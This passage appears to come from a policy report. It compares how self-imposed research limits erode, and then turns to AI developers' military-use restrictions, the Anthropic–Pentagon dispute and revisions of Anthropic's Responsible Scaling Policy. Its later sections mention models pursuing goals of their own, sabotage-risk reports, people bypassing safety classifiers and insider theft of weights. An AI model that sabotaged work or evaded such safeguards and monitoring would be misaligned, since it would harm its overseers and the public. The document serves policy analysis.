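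In June 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into rules for the research it paid for. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding, which shows that an American funder could punish an American researcher for moving work abroad. No German university or Japanese science council had a comparable penalty.

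The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or allowed them with simple precautions. The usual explanation is that the dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. Commercial interest was also growing. Companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976, did not have to follow the rules, and university scientists did not want to fall behind them. It is hard to say how much each reason contributed, but a safety rule should loosen as evidence of safety builds up. There is no comparable evidence that would lead supporters of a civil clause to agree that they no longer need it.

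### The 14-day limit

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory began as advice to governments. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock did so in 1984. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's axis, appears by about day 14. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins. The Warnock committee wanted to allow some research while respecting people who objected to it. It did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status at this point.

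Britain put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990, but the United States did not. In Japan, the limit rests largely on government guidelines not tied to any law, according to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*. Still, *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds some version of the limit in almost every country whose rules specifically permit embryo research.

For a long time, the 14-day limit did not stop any experiments. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that scientists could keep embryos alive for only five or six days when the law was made. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew them for about two weeks and then ended the experiments. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, the British team had to stop by law, while the American team stopped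 out of respect for an international norm.

The norm changed five years later, in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed growing embryos past day 14 from its list of prohibited activities. The society's guidelines are influential but not legally binding. Under the new version, a country could consider such projects one by one if its laws allowed them and its public broadly supported them. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the society's working group reached this decision. Most members wanted to extend the limit and some disagreed, but all eventually accepted the change. The group worried that a blanket ban could hold back important research.

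The group also decided that the limit should not apply to embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells and which can imitate the development of a whole early embryo. Most laws do not treat these models as embryos, so research that would be illegal on an embryo can move to these increasingly similar models in the same laboratory.

A commentary from the Royal Society of Canada warned that this research could move to countries without relevant laws or guidelines. It also criticized the society that removed the ban for not consulting the public first.

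The legal limit in Britain is still 14 days, but pressure to extend it is growing. The fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended a longer limit. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Within that, the regulator would enforce a separate time limit for each project as a condition of its licence. In 2017 the council saw no strong case for expecting quick progress from longer experiments, but it now believes they could lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful fertility treatment. In the Netherlands, the national health council has proposed 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.

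Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questioned whether the 14-day limit had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she pointed out that scientists began asking for an extension once they could nearly reach day 14. They also stand to gain from the change and are the ones promising benefits from it. Norah Fogarty of King's College London replied in effect that the decision belongs to society, and that public participants in the council's review supported research on miscarriage and congenital conditions. Both could be right, since people may have sincerely accepted the limit in 1990 because it blocked no research that was then possible, and sincerely changed their minds once it did.

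### The cases side by side

The table compares these four cases with the German and Japanese ones. The German entries describe universities' own clauses, because the state laws had a separate history.

| Feature | CERN | US campus secrecy rules | Recombinant DNA | 14-day limit | German civil clauses | Japanese pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the rule written? | Treaty | University policy | Open letter, then grant conditions | Law in Britain, guidelines in many other places | University constitutions and senate resolutions | SCJ statements and university policies |
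| Who can change it? | All member states together | At Stanford, the faculty senate | The scientists who proposed it, then the NIH | Parliament for the law, the ISSCR for its guideline | The university senate | The SCJ, or each university for its own policy |
| Can anyone check for a breach? | Partly | Yes, in the contract | Mostly, through biosafety committees | Yes, by counting days | Rarely | Partly, from ATLA's published awards |
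| Are rivals bound? | Members and formal partners | No, though several had similar rules | The pause asked everyone; the funding rules bound only funded institutions | In most countries that permit the research | No | All universities received the request, but none had to follow it |
| What does keeping it cost? | Little | Secret contracts | Seven months' delay, then safety measures | Nothing until about 2016, then later-stage research | Little at most universities | Little until 2015, then large grants |
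| Can the work move? | Yes, to members' own laboratories | Yes, to SRI and Draper | Yes, to companies and abroad | Yes, to other countries or embryo models | Yes, to institutes and companies | Yes, to companies and public institutes |
| How long has it held? | Since 1954 | At Stanford, since 1969 | Seven months for the pause; two years for the first strict rules | British law since 1990; ISSCR ban until 2021 | Bremen's since 1986, in softer form since 2012; Kassel's from 2013 to 2026 | Text since 1950; most universities stayed away from ATLA until about 2022 |
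| How did it erode? | No clear erosion | Relocation | Planned end, then rewriting | Rewriting of the guideline, relocation to models | Disuse, reinterpretation, rewriting and, in future, perhaps override | Disuse, relocation and some rewriting |

Several rules went untested for decades, so their age overstates their strength. It is fairer to count from when keeping the rule first meant giving something up. The ISSCR's ban lasted five years after the 2016 experiments. Most Japanese universities stayed away from ATLA for about five years after its budget jumped in 2017. Kassel changed its clause four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although nobody has shown that the university ever lost a contract because of the clause. Stanford's rule meant giving something up from the start and has lasted 57 years. CERN's rule may never have faced a serious test.

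### How many people have to agree

The 14-day limit on embryo research is the best evidence that it matters who can change a rule. The same experiments put pressure on both the British law and the international guideline. A scientific society could change its guideline alone and did so within five years, while the law has not changed after ten. This is only one comparison, and Parliament may have left the law alone because it was busy or wanted to avoid a fight over embryos. But requiring Parliament to approve a change is supposed to cause that kind of delay.

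Rules written into law can still be repealed or loosened. North Rhine-Westphalia's civil clause stayed in state law for only about five years, and Bremen's is now under threat. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, regulations from the 1990s in effect prevented government funding of military research at civilian institutions. According to Altmann and colleagues, a minister introduced guidelines in 2018 that allowed such funding unless it supported offensive weapons, and the government has since loosened the rules further.

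A single government or parliamentary majority could make each of these changes. Changing CERN's rule requires the consent of many governments, which are unlikely to all agree at the same time. The number of independent parties who must agree therefore seems to matter more than the rule's legal status. Having the same rule in two places can also help. When North Rhine-Westphalia repealed its law, universities there kept their own clauses.

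Even so, a rule can last without legal protection. Stanford's faculty senate could abolish the university's secrecy rule on its own but has chosen to keep it. The Rockefeller team stopped in 2016 without a law forcing it to. Legal force may therefore affect how quickly someone can change a rule more than whether scientists currently obey it.

### Rules that people can check

A clear test seems to protect a rule from disuse and reinterpretation. No one can plausibly argue that a 14-day limit allows day 20, whereas Bremen's government interpreted "peaceful" to include the armed forces. Stanford's staff check ordinary paperwork for secrecy terms before the university signs anything, but nobody in Kassel was assigned to check.

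Strict wording alone is not enough to make a limit hold. Bremen's clause was among the strictest, but it did not prevent armaments projects, which the university's leadership reportedly admitted to. The declarations required by the Technical University of Berlin may have worked better, but the university's lack of defence ministry funding is only weak evidence of that.

A clear test helps much less when people openly want a different rule. The ISSCR knew precisely what its limit forbade and removed it for that reason. Precision can even leave a gap, as it did with embryo models. Australian officials closed that gap by interpreting the existing law to cover the models. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council, wrote in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that this had effectively halted the research in Australia.

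### Rivals and outlets

These cases offer little support for the idea that a rule survives if it also binds rivals. That idea fits the model of shared promises, in which institutions abandon a limit when their rivals do. Nearly every country that permitted embryo research had the 14-day limit, but the ISSCR still loosened it. Stanford has kept its rule even though other institutions nearby did secret research.

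Fear of rivals may matter even when no rival has acted. Hamm warned that Britain risked losing its lead in embryo research because its law was out of date. In the same article, she wrote that many countries were considering reform but none had acted.

The American campus rules probably survived partly because work could move elsewhere. The armed forces could still get their research from SRI and Draper, so they had less reason to fight Stanford's senate or MIT. But work could move elsewhere in every case in the table, including those where the rule weakened. Moving it reduces pressure from a funder who only wants the results, but helps less when politicians want universities themselves to show support for the armed forces, or when researchers want the money for their own laboratories.

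### Strong rules or weak pressure

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of all these features, and they are not a random sample. CERN, Asilomar and the 14-day limit are famous partly because they worked for a time. A department that promised in 1970 to refuse army contracts and forgot the promise two years later is unlikely to appear in any comparison. The German list includes many obscure clauses, so German universities may look worse than they would if the American list were equally complete.

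A more serious problem is that institutions may adopt the strongest rules where they expect the least pressure. Governments could agree to a nearly unchangeable ban at CERN because they did their weapons research at home. British legislators set the time limit for embryo research more than a week beyond what laboratories could then reach. The same pattern appears among weak rules. The Academy of Media Arts in Cologne adopted a civil clause in 2024, during the new debate about defence, and committed itself to exclusively peaceful and non-military goals. Arms companies are unlikely to offer the academy contracts to develop weapons, though its designers may well face hard questions about propaganda and the media.

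Low pressure does not explain everything, though. If it did, Stanford's rule would have failed early, Japanese universities would have taken ATLA's money in 2017, and the British embryo law would have changed about as fast as the ISSCR's guideline. These examples suggest that protections and convictions can delay erosion. Stanford's is the only one in which the delay has lasted decades, and its rule had both a test that staff could check and an outlet for the work it excluded.

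How much an institution gives up by keeping a rule looks like the most important influence in the table, and the institution can partly control it. CERN's members reduced it by giving CERN a secure budget. Stanford's senate reduced it by banning secrecy but allowing open military research, so the university could keep taking defence money. A German university could copy Stanford's rule and would probably find it easier to defend than a civil clause, both in court and in the senate. But it would have to accept an openly published project to improve a tank's armour, which is the kind of research most supporters of civil clauses want to prevent.

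## AI developers' limits on military use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all set limits on what armed forces may do with their technology. These limits are the AI industry's closest counterpart to a civil clause, although they mostly concern products and customers, whereas a civil clause concerns research. Google and OpenAI later dropped much of their limits. Anthropic kept two of its limits in 2026, and the US government punished the company.

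### Google's list of 2018

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. According to the news agency AP, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles days later. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) describes months of debate inside the company.

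Google listed four kinds of AI application that it would not pursue, including technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list might have allowed Project Maven, since software that sorts drone footage does not obviously have injury as its main purpose. Pressure from staff ended that contract.

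The list probably cost Google some business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2022 it accepted a share of the contract that replaced JEDI. Cloud computing has many uses and the list did not clearly forbid it, but Google may have begun to interpret the list more loosely.

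In a 2024 version of its list of AI applications it would not pursue, Google noted that the list "may evolve". The company deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Its new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google had used the second phrase in the old list to define technologies it would refuse to build.

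Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited both rivalry and security in a blog post explaining Google's rewritten limits. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". By then OpenAI had narrowed its own ban, Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies, and those agencies were already using Anthropic's model, Claude. The timing fits the theory that a promise fails when rivals do not share it. Google did not need anyone else's consent to rewrite its limits.

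### OpenAI's ban of military uses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". The company then replaced it with a shorter policy that still barred users from trying to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. This allowed an army to use the models for planning or paperwork, for example. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

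This was also a case of rewriting the limit, and larger military projects soon followed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defence against drones, and in June 2025 the US defence department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The sequence suggests that the prospect of new customers influenced the change, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason. There is no public record of OpenAI turning away military customers under the old policy, so it is hard to say whether the ban had lost it any business.

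### What the defence department asked of Anthropic

Anthropic did far more military work than a civil clause would allow. Its terms for the defence department permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Among other restrictions, the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, and most of its facts are undisputed.

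In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar condition into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's rule partly eroded too, as it gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, but it refused to give up the last two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

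On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later noted that the two threats conflicted, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

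Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He also stressed that he wanted AI to help defend democracies and that Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei about the contract: "we are very close here".

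### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably see Anthropic as a risk |
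| Effect | Strikes down one designation; blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Leaves the other designation in force |

The judges disagreed about why Anthropic had been punished. In an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court had already called the company's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had mainly reacted to Anthropic's public statements. Her ruling therefore protects a developer's right to argue for limits but does not oblige the Pentagon to accept them. She stressed that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

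Lin and the appeals court's majority also disagreed about the danger. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch off a model it had delivered. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was concerned about what the company might do before delivery. He wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also took seriously the risk that military operations could fail because a model shut down, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

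Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao emphasised at the hearing in May that such models are unpredictable. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other developers' models. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why only Anthropic received the label, which leaves the department's distrust of the company as the remaining explanation.

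Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use it.

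### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes", almost the same wording Anthropic had refused. Yet OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

To enforce these limits, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety software and can check for breaches. The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that a later change in the law would not loosen the contract, because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today.

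If this works as described, OpenAI can detect a breach more easily than Anthropic could. But a limit that forbids only what the law already forbids is not a voluntary one. OpenAI's terms add a restriction if the law becomes looser, or if its software blocks a use that is lawful now. A supplier that could block lawful uses would also have more control over military operations than Anthropic ever had, and Hegseth said he would not accept such control.

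After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional terms within days, including an assurance that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) found the company's explanations muddled. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though his company had just lost the business to OpenAI, a competitor.

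Google also signed a deal, despite opposition from its staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a failed internal attempt to stop it. He says that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that Hassabis later said its AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the deletion of the list in 2025. Turner left in protest and is not a neutral witness, but a Google director also resigned over the company's new Pentagon contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

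The Pentagon could therefore turn to other suppliers, an example of relocation. Anthropic's refusal may still have had some influence on those suppliers. OpenAI promised limits on the same two uses and tightened its terms under public pressure that the dispute had helped create.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and the armed forces answer to both, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued more carefully in a statement published by the institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

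Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. The department's negotiator said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he described the meeting correctly, the worry about a veto was reasonable, at least for uses covered by that limit.

Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the two limits reflected a judgement about what the technology can safely do and a concern for democratic values. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

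The government's argument is strong against a company that interferes during an operation, but weaker against terms that a buyer knows in advance and can reject. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the work, and the Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's terms alone could not stop it from doing anything lawful. If every capable developer had insisted on the same terms, a few companies would have been setting military policy, and the democratic objection would be much harder to answer.

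"Lawful" also leaves room for disagreement. The executive usually interprets the law first, often in secret, and courts may take years to correct its mistakes. Legislators could settle the question by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Developers would then have less reason to set their own limits, and the government could no longer object that unelected people had written them.

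### Why Anthropic's limits held

Google and OpenAI could change their published rules whenever they liked. Anthropic had written its limits into its contract with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon had to ask it to remove them. Anthropic refused to remove some of them, and the refusal became public. The contract alone does not explain why Anthropic kept those limits, because it agreed to drop its other restrictions in the same negotiations.

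The narrow wording helped Anthropic because excluding only two uses let it keep most of its military business and defend its position without opposing the armed forces. Staff opinion is a less consistent explanation. Employees forced Google out of Project Maven in 2018 but failed to stop the deal in 2026. Management may have become less afraid of them, since Google had fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. At Anthropic, the leadership itself wanted the limits, apparently more from conviction than calculation. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" of founding the company.

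Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. But the company estimated that the full set of punitive measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. In the earlier model of shared promises, a penalty for keeping a promise has the same effect as a larger offer for breaking it. Amodei tried to limit the damage in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, saying that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers.

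Lin suspended the measures at issue in her court on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's order, so Anthropic never had to endure their full effects for long. The government also wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, according to news reports cited in her ruling, the NSA and NASA began using the company's new model, Mythos. A developer with a weaker product, fewer private customers or a less sympathetic judge might have given in.

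Anthropic's two limits may not last equally long. Its objection to autonomous weapons rests largely on doubts about Claude's reliability, so more reliable models could remove it without any pressure from the Pentagon. More capable models strengthen its objection to mass surveillance, which is about citizens' rights.

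## AI developers' promises to pause or hold back models

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause work on its models if its safety measures fell behind them. It removed that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026, the same day Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop its limits on military use.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A developer that writes a frontier safety framework names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it and lists the safeguards a model with that capability needs. In the strictest frameworks, the developer also promises to stop if the safeguards are not ready.

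A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It then needs the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous answers). They also include protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

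Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin because a model could become dangerous between tests. The company would test again whenever a model's effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, had grown fourfold. Each test was meant to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. A model that barely passed one test would therefore still be below the threshold at the next.

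Anthropic found its testing rules hard to carry out. In October 2024 it reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The company was probably taking its rules seriously, since it disclosed even a three-day delay, but it responded to both failures by relaxing them. It dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

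### The promise of 2023 and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The policy had always included an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces this exception through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

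In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if a rival, even an ordinary competitor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, although it would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that the promise was unconditional.

| Version | Promise to stop | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
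|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are missing, except in an extreme emergency | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | As before | Two levels: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise; delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
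| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, with a reminder that Anthropic is free to pause | Replacing all its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress, observed or expected, that automation plausibly explains |

Anthropic made two other changes shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. At the end of March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May it reduced the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had recruited or coerced.

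Anthropic argued that theft of the model weights by its own employees was not the main danger. In its biological weapons scenario, many people use a model without safeguards, and they would be more likely to gain that access by bypassing the classifiers than by stealing the weights. That may well be correct, but the standard still became easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

The release of Claude Opus 4 is nonetheless some of the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, only that it could not rule this out. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, stressed how much effort the safeguards had taken, and a purely symbolic policy would not have led the company to make that effort.

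### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including ASL-3. It moved the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, to its recommendations for the industry. Of these, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

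In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the company concludes that the industry is creating a high risk but goes ahead because its own contribution is small. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of the board's members.

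The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be sure of this. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain publicly how it had contained the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, so it continued some of this work without the obligation.

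Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
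| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Any other situation | No commitment to delay |

A close race in which one competitor is careless falls into the last row. Anthropic itself describes this as the situation to worry about, and a single careless company is enough to cancel the commitment in the second row. The commitment in the first row is temporary, because a company that delays while others continue will eventually lose its lead. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it was always free to do.

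Anthropic can also change the RSP again without outside consent, which makes it about as easy to rewrite as a German civil clause. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

### The argument about rivals

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on all the leading developers, so one company's pause would not remove it. The earlier model of shared promises includes this effect, but Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could do harm, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models.

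That argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. The company has some grounds for this belief, since 11 other companies adopted frameworks after it published its own. But any developer would like to believe this about itself, and one that was wrong would reason the same way.

The argument also rests on a forecast of what rivals would do. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to.

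Williams and Freund report a further reason from Karnofsky. He argued that the old policy gave the company a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since finding that it had could require a pause. He also thought that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security. If so, keeping the promise could have meant stopping for years.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used the exception. They thought dropping it openly was better than either. They had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the Risk Reports because these cover some models the company uses internally but has not released.

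Critics of Anthropic's change to its promise still have substantial objections. They argued that releasing a dangerous model in breach of the promise would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report in which the company admits high risk and defends the release will attract much less attention. A real pause would also have shown governments that a leading developer considered the danger serious. The critics feared that other companies would cite the change when weakening their own frameworks. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Some say the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

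Another critic blames money. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise, and that by 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in value and filed to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

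Anthropic faced a different kind of funding pressure from German and Japanese universities. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand, so it could have survived a pause better than most companies. But it also had spending commitments that it could meet only if it kept growing. A pause would have cost it far more in 2026 than in 2023, though that may not be why it changed its promise. The effects of competition and funding are also hard to separate, because a company that falls behind its competitors can lose its investors.

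The military dispute probably did not cause the rewrite, despite the shared date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* list a goal set on 19 February for the roadmap that the new policy introduced, so the work was well advanced five days before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Anthropic also gained nothing from the Pentagon by changing the policy.

### The threshold reached in November 2026

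Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of that document, the S-1 prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had done so, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

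The threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, which means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace requires an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not always bring twice the progress.

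Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

That clarification made the threshold harder to reach, as a sceptic would expect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz predicts that a developer whose model crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way will move the line or find a way to ignore it. But four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for firmer data. This fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more honest about a threshold if crossing it has milder consequences, and the consequences of crossing this one are now small.

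Under the policy, Anthropic has to do the following at this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own staff and models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside hackers it rewards for doing so;
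- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

None of this requires a pause. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it reported meeting the hacking goal for its biological weapons classifiers nearly three months early. The conditional promises to delay may now apply too, since they cover models that the company will "imminently develop". But the day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The filing did not name the future models it referred to. It described the company as still "evaluating the implications", and on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

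The old policy was much more demanding. In 2025 it required protection against theft by hostile states for any model capable of a similar acceleration, and Anthropic had promised to stop without that protection. The company would have had to pause or invoke its exception about rivals if it had not reached that level of security by November 2026. The rewrite therefore probably removed an obligation that would soon have mattered.

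### What outside reviewers found

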